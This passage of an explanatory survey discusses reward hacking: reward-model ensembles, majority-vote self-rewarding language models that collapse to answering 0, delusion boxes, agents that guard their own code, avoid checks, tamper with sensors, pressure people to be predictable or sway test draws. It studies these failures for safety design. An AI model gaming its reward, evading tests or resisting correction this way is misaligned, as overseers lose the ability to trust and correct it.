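The same weakness appears when companies train language models. A *reward model* is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it predicts which new answers people will prefer. A language model trained to score well on a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have tried using several reward models at once.

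Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into a reward model five times with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members all started from the same pretrained model.

Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately. In one test, a reward model picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared it with an ordinary summary. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues also applied MOPO's idea to answers by subtracting the standard deviation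 of the scores from their average. This penalty did slightly better for small reward models on summaries, but overall the plain average was usually the best method or close to it.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. About 8% of answers in the training data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was general quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the line between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

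### Why averaging keeps shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality, plus an offset for the question, plus an error that varies from answer to answer. Suppose these errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error in the average of J judges then has variance

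σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Adding judges shrinks the first term, but the second approaches ρσ². If σ² is 1 and the errors are independent, four judges reduce the variance to 0.25 and a hundred reduce it to 0.01. If the correlation is 0.5, four judges reduce it only to 0.625, and a hundred to 0.505.

Disagreement measures the part of the error that the judges don't share. For J judges with the same offset, error variance σ² and correlation ρ between their errors, the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. With four judges, that is 0.75σ² if their errors are independent and 0.375σ² if the correlation is 0.5. The correlated panel has the less reliable average but disagrees half as much, so a penalty on disagreement would penalise the more reliable panel more heavily.

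Applying a different formula to the same scores would not solve this. Suppose we add to each answer's true quality an amount that varies between answers and averages zero, such as a bonus for lists balanced by a deduction for everything else. If we subtract the same amount from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether lists are better or every judge overrates them. We would need evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions about the errors.

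Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a search can exploit errors in the average score when a system generates K answers and keeps the one that scores highest. They assume that the error in the average is no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution with variance v. Leaving the offset aside, the average then overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation. The chosen answer is worse than the best of the K answers by at most twice that amount in expectation.

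With v = 0.625, the limit on overstatement is about 2.1 for 32 answers and 2.9 for 1,024. With independent errors and v = 0.25, the limits fall to 1.3 and 1.9. The result extends to a search that depends on earlier scores only if the errors remain equally well behaved given all the information available to the search. A policy that trains against the judges may well violate this condition, and Afrin and Shihab do not claim to cover that case.

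In one test with real judges, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the plain average gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and adding an uncertainty penalty raised this to 13. Only 3% of the generated answers were correct, so the test was unlikely to reveal a modest advantage.

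Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study training instead of selection. Developers usually train a language model to maximise reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for diverging from the original model. The ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β), so a weaker penalty amplifies errors in the reward. Overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its probability relative to other answers by about 1.6 when β is 1, and by about 148 when β is 0.1.

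Their theorem on ensembles assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as separate runs of the same training procedure. It compares two ideal trained models, one trained on the average of n reward models and the other on the mean of the whole distribution. The gap between the true rewards they earn shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a large ensemble approaches the result of training on the mean. This is the best possible result if the mean equals the true reward, but if the training procedure is biased, the mean includes that bias and adding more models makes the biased result more certain.

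The theorem guarantees little for small ensembles. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant multiplying 1/√n could be as high as about 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally, and cite earlier work such as that of Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Excessive caution and the choice of λ

If λ is too small, the agent exploits the model's errors, and if it is too large, the agent never leaves the recorded behaviour. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) show the second problem with a two-armed slot machine. The first arm pays out half the time, and all the records come from it. Their ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the second arm. With a large enough λ, the agent pulls the first arm forever, even if the second would pay every time. An agent without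 the penalty tries the second arm and keeps whichever is better, so it loses a little if the second arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

The right penalty weight also depends on the task. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that too heavy a penalty can suppress useful imagined experience and limit performance. Performance was sensitive to the weight on its two half-cheetah tasks, but much less so on a simpler task with a point-shaped robot.

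Trying several values of λ in the real environment would help, but offline learning exists for cases where such trials are costly or dangerous. Yu and colleagues searched over a few settings for each dataset and reported the best final performance. The operator of a real turbine could not choose λ that way. (MOPO's u has a further drawback: it includes ordinary randomness as well as ignorance, so an agent may come to prefer people who behave predictably.)

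There is also a more basic doubt about why the penalty works. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true one. This should have made the task easier, but methods of this kind failed completely in most environments.

The problem arises because the agent cuts imagined trajectories short and uses its own estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards that would follow. Some states occur only at the last step, so training never corrects their estimated values. The policy learns to seek the most overestimated of these states, and the error spreads to all the other estimates. With a perfect model, the uncertainty u is zero, so no penalty discourages this. Model errors can't explain the inflated values, because they would have had to produce imagined rewards of around 100 million,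 and the imagined rewards stayed below 10.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mostly been correcting this side effect by accident. If they are right, good benchmark scores are weak evidence that u detects errors in the model, and a penalty tuned on today's models may fail on better ones. They propose being pessimistic about the estimated values instead.

By 2026, penalised planning was no longer the clear default. Ni and colleagues still measure disagreement between the networks but don't reduce the reward for it. When the disagreement grows too large, the imagined trajectory stops and the agent relies on its estimate of the remaining value. Trajectories typically run for 64 to 512 steps, which reduces the influence of that estimate. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and achieved the best results to date on seven. On realistic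 tasks, it did best with low-quality data, where imitating past behaviour is least useful.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. It penalises uncertainty while a trajectory stays close to the model's training data, and ends the trajectory as soon as it moves away from that data.

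## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a trainer can use a single model as an ensemble by asking it the same question many times and comparing the answers. *Majority-vote reward* makes this comparison the model's whole objective. The model samples, say, 16 answers to a question, and the most common one becomes the *label*. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody has to know the right answer, so the method is attractive when answer keys are expensive or the problems are too hard for the people who would write them.

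The earlier checks modified a reward from another source, such as the greenhouse probes. Here the model's agreement with itself is the only reward, as if the owner rewarded the robot whenever its two probes agreed, regardless of their readings.

### How a 60% majority becomes unanimous

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. In ten typical samples, the six wrong answers are the majority and earn 1, while the four right answers earn 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.6. The wrong answers score 0.4 above the average and the right answers 0.6 below it, so training makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

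The next vote therefore starts with a larger wrong majority. If each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5, the shares change as follows:

| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 0.99 |

Once all the samples agree, every reward equals the average, so training no longer changes the answer, even if it is wrong.

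The table assumes that the wrong answer wins every vote. With 16 samples, the right answer would win outright about 14% of the first votes and tie in another 14%, so a run could by chance reinforce the right answer instead. With 64 samples, it would win only about 4%. More samples make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which in this case is wrong.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Let y\* be the model's most probable answer. If gradient ascent maximises the majority-vote reward, the probability of y\* converges to 1, which is reward hacking if y\* is wrong. Strictly, the limit is below 1, because their objective includes the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, the probability of the wrong answer in the example can still reach 99.997%.

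The same drift improves accuracy when the majority is right. Suppose the model's samples split 60–40 between two answers on each of 100 questions, and the majority answer is right on 70 of them. A single sample is right 54% of the time before training (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%) and 70% afterwards, because the model now gives on its first attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. If training on one question didn't affect the answers to others, accuracy could never rise above the 70% that voting achieved at the start.

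### Full reward for answering 0

Zhang and colleagues warned that a model could fool a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw this happen with science questions. They trained several small models on 1,024 questions each, with 16 samples per vote. One, Qwen2.5-3B, improved for a while on physics, chemistry and biology questions, then collapsed after 500 updates.

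The paper prints two of the model's answers from update 846. One question asks how to prepare a sucrose solution, and the other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel that turns against friction. In both cases, the model's reasoning contains the correct result (68.4 grams for the first, and the torque divided by the friction constant for the second), but its final answer is 0. All the samples agreed on 0, so the model earned full reward.

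Zhang and colleagues' proposition doesn't explain this collapse, because it predicts that each question's most likely answer will take over, and 0 was probably never the most likely answer to the sucrose question. A better explanation is that all the questions train the same network. Answering 0 to everything raises agreement on every question at once, so training on any of them can reinforce it. The answers then agree because they share an error, as the readings do when both probes are in one cup.

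Wrong labels alone don't seem to cause such a collapse. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 70% of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science. Those labels stayed fixed during training, whereas majority-vote labels change as the model changes, so the model can increase its reward by making its answers easier to agree on.

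Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, describe a milder failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, without giving it the answers, then tested it on the same problems. The share of samples that matched the vote rose much faster than when they trained with true answers, and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy levelled off around update 125.

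The training raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, but a model trained with true answers reached 62.7%. Some of that lead may be memorisation, since the second model was trained on the answers to its own test. The plateau is better evidence against the vote, because the 60–40 example predicts it. Once the samples agree, the model has nothing left to learn from, even if they are wrong.

### When wrong votes cancel out

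*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that majority-vote training can turn a wrong majority answer into a right one, which could not happen if training on each question affected only that question. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems held out from training. After 20 updates, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would change through resampling alone.

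Their explanation starts from how training combines questions. Each question pulls the network's parameters in some direction, and each update adds up the pulls from a whole batch, which was 256 questions in their runs. A question's own pull accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers, so a wrong label barely affects its own question. The damage depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels pull the parameters in the same direction.

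A calculation with their formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose every pull has length 1 and the pulls from correct labels have an average cosine of 0.02 with one another. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles, and −1 means opposite directions.) The sum of 256 such pulls has length √(256 × (1 + 255 × 0.02)), or about 40. Now suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, which gives 77 errors of length 1, all at right angles to that sum.

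- If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up like a random walk, to √77, or about 9. The update is off course by about 13°. With ten times as many questions, it would be off by only 4°.
- If the errors all point in the same direction, they add up to 77. The update is off course by about 63°, and a larger batch doesn't help.

Wilson and colleagues then measured the pulls in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the true-label update was between 1.00 and 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1). In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were no more aligned with one another than the pulls from a random reward were.

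In the most convincing test, they corrupted true labels deliberately. They reversed the reward for a share of the answers, either at random or by a rule based on length, which hit the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one in Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Rewards reversed | At random | By length |
| --- | --- | --- |
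| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors left the update's direction intact even at a rate of 30%, but when the same share of errors followed a single rule, the update pointed slightly away from the truth. This also fits Rahman and colleagues' result with fixed wrong labels, because the wrong answer a model gives most often differs from question to question.

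Rewards for confidence do worse than majority vote on this measure because they favour the same kind of answer everywhere. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded models for how confidently they chose each word, performance collapsed in every setting.

Majority-vote training can have the right direction at each update and still produce different results from training with true labels. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. Over the 20 updates, the gap between the majority-vote reward and actual accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15, but it hardly changed in the run with true labels. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive updates add up slightly faster than in a random walk. They also point out that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness,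 so a Qwen model's gains are weak evidence that its votes were informative.

The explanation and the collapse are probably compatible. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 20 updates, before they had used a fifth of their questions. Qwen2.5-3B collapsed after 500 updates, when it had seen each of its 1,024 questions about 30 times, if each update used 64 questions. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when a model revisits the same questions until its errors accumulate, or when many questions lead it to the same misconception. They didn't test either case, but AIME training, which repeats the same 30 problems, seems close to the first.

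Whether majority-vote training helps also depends on the starting model. In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training kept improving under majority vote. An instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. They then trained the base version of that model on 43,500 problems with worked solutions whose final answers were known to be correct, and after that, majority-vote training improved it. Training on the same problems with the reasoning removed did not have this effect.

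### Repairs that use only the model's answers

One group of repairs changes how the trainer uses the votes. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, make three changes:

1. Every distinct answer serves as a possible label, with a weight that increases with its share of the votes. In the 60–40 example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would reduce the wrong answer's advantage from 0.4 to 0.08. This slows the drift to a fifth of its speed but doesn't reverse it.
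2. If even the most common answer has too few votes, all the samples get zero reward and a further penalty. This pushes the model to try something else instead of reinforcing a guess.
3. Questions on which the original model was uncertain count for less. A frozen copy of that model sets these weights before training, so the model cannot increase a question's weight by becoming more uniform.

Yang and colleagues sort samples into a more confident and a less confident group, discard the second, and take the most common answer among the rest. They also remove any confident answer that matches the most common answer in the discarded group. They give less weight to questions on which the samples contain very few distinct answers, since near-unanimity is a symptom of collapse. Samples also agree when the model reliably gets the answer right, so this rule will slow some legitimate learning.

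Yu and colleagues distrust low agreement because the majority answer is then often wrong, while Yang and colleagues distrust very high agreement because the model may have produced it artificially. Both concerns are reasonable, and the level of agreement alone isn't enough to determine which one applies to a given question.

Zhang and colleagues instead base the reward on the intermediate reasoning steps. They stop each sampled response at every step and measure how likely the model is, at that point, to give each of the final answers that appeared among the samples. A response gets a higher reward if its steps consistently favour its own answer. In correct responses to general-knowledge questions, about 82% of steps favoured the response's own answer, compared with 24% in incorrect ones.

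This reward should help with the sucrose question while some samples still end in 68.4, because reasoning that leads to 68.4 would count against a final answer of 0. But the alternative answers come only from the other samples. Once every sample ends in 0, there are none to compare 0 with, and Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a perfect consistency score. They add a bonus for unlikely reasoning steps, partly to keep the answers varied enough for comparison.

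### Checking answers with a program

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add evidence from outside the model. A second language model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the output matches the solution's final answer, the solution passes and gets five votes instead of one. Suppose six solutions give the wrong answer and four give the right one, and two of the right ones pass. The right answer then wins by 12 votes to 6. If two of the wrong solutions also pass by mistake, the wrong answer wins by 14 to 12.

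They also tried logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The second model translates each puzzle into logical constraints, and a solver program checks them. The table compares accuracy after plain majority-vote training, after each repair, and after training with true answers. The tests and models differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

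| Repair | Outside evidence during training | Test | Majority vote | Repair | True answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | None | Qwen3-4B-Base, average of six tests | 42.2% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | None | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 22.1% | 23.5% | 62.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 67.8% | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | Program output | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% | – |
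| Liao and colleagues | Logic solver | 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, logic puzzles | 48.6% | 78.5% | – |

Yu and colleagues' result is the best case for relying on the model's answers alone. The average slightly overstates it, because the repaired model beat the one trained on true answers by seven points on one science test. On the four mathematics tests, majority vote averaged 40.0%, the repair 46.1% and true answers 49.0%, so the repair closed about two-thirds of the gap. Simpler filters helped far less. Training only on questions with high agreement averaged 42.8% across the six tests, and using fixed labels from the original model averaged 43.1%.

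None of these three repairs can detect a wrong answer that the model gives often, confidently and with consistent reasoning. They make better use of information already in the model, and they may delay a collapse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

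Independent evidence helped more on the logic puzzles than in mathematics. The model solved 52.1% of the puzzles before any training. Training with plain majority voting lowered its accuracy, while training with the solver's checks raised it by 26 points. In mathematics, the program checks still beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test.

Only part of that gain came from running code. On AIME 2024, adding a second model that judged the solutions without running anything raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running the programs raised it to 20.8%. When the model being trained wrote its own checking programs, accuracy was 16.7%. For two other models, self-written checks did nearly as well as checks written by a separate model.

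The second model's verdicts were right only 73% to 75% of the time, so Liao and colleagues give verified answers extra votes instead of discarding the rest. With a very weak second model, the labels were less stable than under plain voting. Each program follows the solution it checks, so it can catch an arithmetic error more easily than a misreading of the problem. A solution that sets up the wrong equation and solves it correctly may well pass.

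## Avoiding whatever triggers the check

A language model rewarded for agreeing with itself can keep a perfect record by answering 0 to every question. An agent that acts in the world can also do so by *avoidance*, which means staying out of situations where its check might fail, including harmless or useful ones. The check can't detect avoidance because the agent's sensors and predictor may be working properly.

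### Four agents and a box

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that could all use a delusion box and differed in what they maximised:

- The reward-seeking agent maximises its total reward over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
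- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time.

If the reward-seeking agent expects ordinary work to earn r = 0.5, its threshold for using the box, 1/(2 − r), is two-thirds. The goal-seeking agent may need far less evidence. If faking the goal takes three observations and reaching it takes ten actions, faking it is worth more than P(box) × 2⁻³ and reaching it is worth less than 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore uses the box once P(box) exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is under 1%.

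The prediction-seeking agent comes closest to the greenhouse robot's check, because its utility depends on whether its forecasts match its observations. An ideal predictor makes roughly log₂(1/ρ) errors before it settles on an environment with initial probability ρ. Suppose the agent gives a combined probability of 1/8 to the environments that contain a box, and one in a million to the exact environment it is in. It would believe the box exists after about three errors, but would need about 20 to identify its exact environment. It programs the box to show a predictable sequence and so avoids the remaining errors.

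The knowledge-seeking agent can't rule out any possibilities about the world behind the box by using observations it programmed itself. It has to let the real observations through, so it is the only one of the four agents that doesn't use the box constantly. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version that chooses its actions with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

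### An agent that only stays intact

Ring and Orseau also describe a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is the same as at the start, and 0 otherwise. Its only objective is to pass the unchanged-code check. The environment can rewrite the agent's code, so the agent benefits from learning about dangers, as long as it can do so safely.

In some environments, the agent permanently stops exploring. Suppose action 1 leaves the code alone, while action 0 deletes it for one step and then restores it. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless, or even the only protection against some new threat, the agent would never find out.

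A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can end up behaving like an agent that only guards its integrity. Ring and Orseau show this for a special case in which the only alternative to the agent's own program is a simple one that always shows a reward of 0. The box gives the agent a reward of 1 for as long as it keeps its own code, so it can lose reward only by losing that code. Both agents therefore protect their code and have no reason to do a task such as watering a greenhouse.

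Adding a reward for work helps, but the robot still has reason to avoid whatever triggers the check. The earlier calculations used a single false-alarm rate, q, for the greenhouse robot. In practice the rate depends on the situation, which the robot chooses. During ordinary watering, the forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the check fails when forecast and reading differ by more than 9.5 points. Suppose that a new drip line would do the job better, but the predictor has little experience with it and its forecasts' errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. The check would then fail about 24% of the time even when nothing was wrong.

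| Method | False alarms | Reward without a check | Under a gate | With a penalty of 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual watering | 0.3% | 10 | 9.97 | 9.6 |
| New drip line | 24% | 12 | 9.1 | −24 |

A gate never makes idling better than honest work, but here it makes the robot reject the better method. If the robot used the drip line for a few weeks, the predictor would learn and false alarms would become rare. Because the robot avoids the drip line, the false alarm rate stays at 24%, and the drip line becomes another action 0. Such caution is useful to an offline planner, which can't test its model's mistakes, but this robot could easily test the drip line.

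### The dark room problem

The *free-energy principle*, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has a similar difficulty. It says that organisms act to minimise surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that an organism's model gives to what it senses. An event with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 carries about 10 bits. Nothing unexpected happens in a dark, silent room, and the *dark room problem* is to explain why animals don't find one and stay there.

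Hunger alone does not solve the dark room problem. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), cite the philosopher Colin Klein's point that someone lying in the dark could predict their growing hunger perfectly well, right up to death.

One reply relies on built-in expectations. In a 2012 dialogue, Thornton, Friston and Clark distinguish between how much an animal's sensations vary and how surprising they are under its model. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance to an hour of darkness and about a 1/8 chance to each of eight outdoor scenes. An hour in the dark room then carries 6.6 bits of surprise and an hour outside about 3, even though the room never changes. Animals that evolved in caves have a different model and do stay in the dark.

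The difficulty is that a suitable expectation can explain any behaviour. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answer that expectations are optimistic in a principled way. In their example, a starving body still expects adequate blood sugar, and the animal acts to make that true. They argue that specific predictions follow once a theorist has set out an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations.

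Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), respond with a "Homeostatic Room", which has a thermostat and a drip that supplies food and water. The room would meet every bodily expectation, yet few people would stay in it. They also argue that which predictions count as optimistic depends on what someone wants, although the theory was supposed to work without referring to wants.

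That objection is strong against a theory of the mind but weaker against an engineering proposal, because designers can give an agent whatever expectations they like. The greenhouse robot could have a fixed expectation that the bed's moisture is 0.7, and it would leave a dark room to water the bed. But then the expectation is the objective, and the check does nothing to get the robot out of the room. If the expectation is about the probes' readings, the robot could also satisfy it by putting the probes in a pot of damp soil.

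The other main reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences* (2020), is that an agent minimising surprise over the long term has to explore, because what it learns now prevents surprises later. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has said how long the long term is. The length can determine whether the agent explores. If exploring adds 5 bits of surprise an hour for ten hours and then removes 1 bit an hour, it lowers total surprise only after 60 hours, so an agent that plans one day ahead stays where it is. The argument also requires that the room produce some surprise, since knowledge can't reduce a surprise of zero.

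### When the world won't keep still

In some environments, an agent has to work hard to avoid surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with no reward except

r = log p(s)

where s is the agent's new state and p is a probability distribution fitted to the states it has already visited in that episode. If the greenhouse robot's readings have averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 76 earns 4.5 less than a reading of 70. If they have varied more, with a standard deviation of 6, a reading of 76 costs only 0.5, but even a reading of 70 earns 1.1 less than before. The agent therefore does best by settling into a narrow range early and staying there.

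Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered if the agent does nothing useful:

| Task | Source of disorder | What the agent learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tetris | New blocks keep arriving | To clear rows, with near-perfect play and no deaths |
| Doom, two scenarios | Enemies throw fireballs | To dodge them |
| Humanoid near a cliff | It starts out sliding towards the edge | To brace itself and stop at the edge |
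| Humanoid on a treadmill | The platform moves backwards at 1 m/s | To jump forward and stay on longer |
| Humanoid on a pedestal | Random pushes and thrown objects | To stay on top |

In Tetris, it did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents rewarded for novelty got worse at the game, because they built ever more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them.

Berseth and colleagues also measured how unstable each environment was by comparing the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the states visited by a surprise-minimising agent, a novelty-seeking agent and an agent playing at random. In one Doom scenario, minimising surprise lowered entropy by 43.1 relative to random play and seeking novelty hardly changed it, so the states visited in random play were already about as varied as possible. In the Atari game Berzerk, minimising surprise lowered entropy by only 2.9, while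 seeking novelty raised it by 17.2. Most Atari games lacked the Doom pattern, and Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do badly on them.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) tests agents in two small worlds, one with butterflies that move at random and the other a static maze. The surprise-minimising agent caught the butterflies, which stopped them moving, but in the maze it learned to stand still. The surprise-maximising agent avoided the butterflies and found the maze's exit. A third agent switched between the two objectives, favouring whichever moved entropy further from its level under random play, and it consistently solved the maze. Applied to a self-integrity check, this method would in some episodes reward the robot for failing the check.

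An unstable world doesn't guarantee useful caution either. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) added a surprise term to agents that had to get past a predator, hoping that they would learn to wait at the entrance as mice do. They didn't, and the paper blames the fact that the term penalises every surprise alike. (The formula it prints has the opposite sign from that of Berseth and colleagues and would reward surprise, so this is weak evidence.)

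A greenhouse is fairly unstable, since soil dries out and the weather changes, so a robot that minimised surprise might well learn to water regularly. But unlike the Tetris agent, which could not blank out its view of the board, the greenhouse robot has the cup, where the readings never change.

### Making people predictable

Holtman considers penalising the car-factory agent when the expected standard deviation of its production is too high. The penalty helps by making the agent gather more information and avoid gambles that raise average output but make production erratic. But people are often the least predictable part of an agent's surroundings, so the penalty also gives the agent a reason to press them to become more predictable.

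Suppose the greenhouse's owner opens the door on half of afternoons, at random, and the bed loses 10 points of moisture each time. This raises the standard deviation of the forecast's errors from 3 points to √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8. If the owner came every afternoon, or never, the standard deviation would stay at 3. The robot can therefore lower it equally well by jamming the door shut or by nagging the owner into visiting daily. Asking the owner about the day's plans would also work, and designers would have to make sure this was the easiest option.

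Holtman points out that people already face pressure to be predictable, for example from the signals road engineers use to make drivers more predictable. But an agent might apply so much pressure that it becomes incompatible with human freedom or dignity. The design exempts people's use of the terminal through which they change the reward function, so they could use it to reduce the penalty. They would first have to notice the pressure, which may be hard if it builds up slowly.

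### What the countermeasures cost

An agent benefits from avoiding tests only if its choices affect which tests it faces. The owner could pick hours at random each morning and make the robot spend them on the drip line, so it would face the harder test even if it otherwise kept to its routine. The robot must not be able to predict these hours, or it could take its probes out of the cup just before each inspection. Random tests reduce production somewhat and expose real plants to untried methods. If they replace constant checking, they also need larger penalties, as occasional audits do.

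The robot would still have a reason to influence whoever draws the lots, much as an agent may learn to evade interruption. Holtman's remedy for lobbying is to compensate the agent exactly for each change to its reward function. That would ruin a test, because it would also compensate a robot with its probes in the cup for the failure it expected. Designers could instead add a fixed reward for each test, equal to what an honest robot expects to lose. With a penalty of 150, an honest robot expects to lose about 36 on the drip-line test, so adding 36 leaves it no worse off. A tampering robot that fails 90% of the time loses 135 on average, so it is still about 99 worse off.

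This removes the honest robot's motive for avoiding tests but not the tampering robot's, so the robot must still be unable to influence the draw. Designers also have to know the false-alarm rate of every test. If the compensation is 50, the robot has a reason to arrange extra tests, and if it is 20, the robot still avoids them. A robot indifferent to tests also has no reason to keep the testing equipment in working order. Holtman notes a similar concern, that an agent might dismantle its stop button for spare parts.

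Rewarding information gives the agent a positive reason to try the drip line. The agent must not be rewarded for surprise itself, because it can get endless surprise from a television showing static. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) compared two curious agents with an agent without curiosity, in a maze where they carried a noisy television that they could watch at any time. The television attracted both curious agents, and only one of them did better than the agent without curiosity, by a moderate margin. Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) call this failure a "curiosity trap" in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*.

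Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, propose rewarding only the surprise that learning can remove:

U = I − λN, where I = H − N

H is the expected surprise of the next state, N is the part of that surprise that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the environment worked, and λ sets the penalty on N. Suppose a coin is either double-headed or double-tailed, with equal probability. The first toss has H = 1 bit and N = 0, so it is worth 1, and later tosses are worth 0. A coin that the agent knows to be fair has H = N = 1, so with λ = 0.5 every toss is worth −0.5.

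In practice, I is hard to measure. Furutanpey and Dustdar first define it through disagreement among several networks, but the networks converged until they disagreed by only about 10⁻⁷, so they instead use a bonus based on how often the agent has tried each action. Once the agent has learned how everything behaves, only the penalty on randomness remains, and the agent goes back to the quietest option. They intend this, but it means that rewarding information only postpones avoidance in a stable world.

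The bonus can also draw the robot away from its work. Under the gate, a bonus of about 0.9 an hour would be enough to make the drip line worth trying. With the penalty of 150, it would have to be more than 33, over three times the reward for an hour of ordinary watering. A bonus that large might also lead the robot to flood the bed to see what happens. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence because it doesn't deceive itself, but such an agent's objective doesn't include keeping the plants alive.

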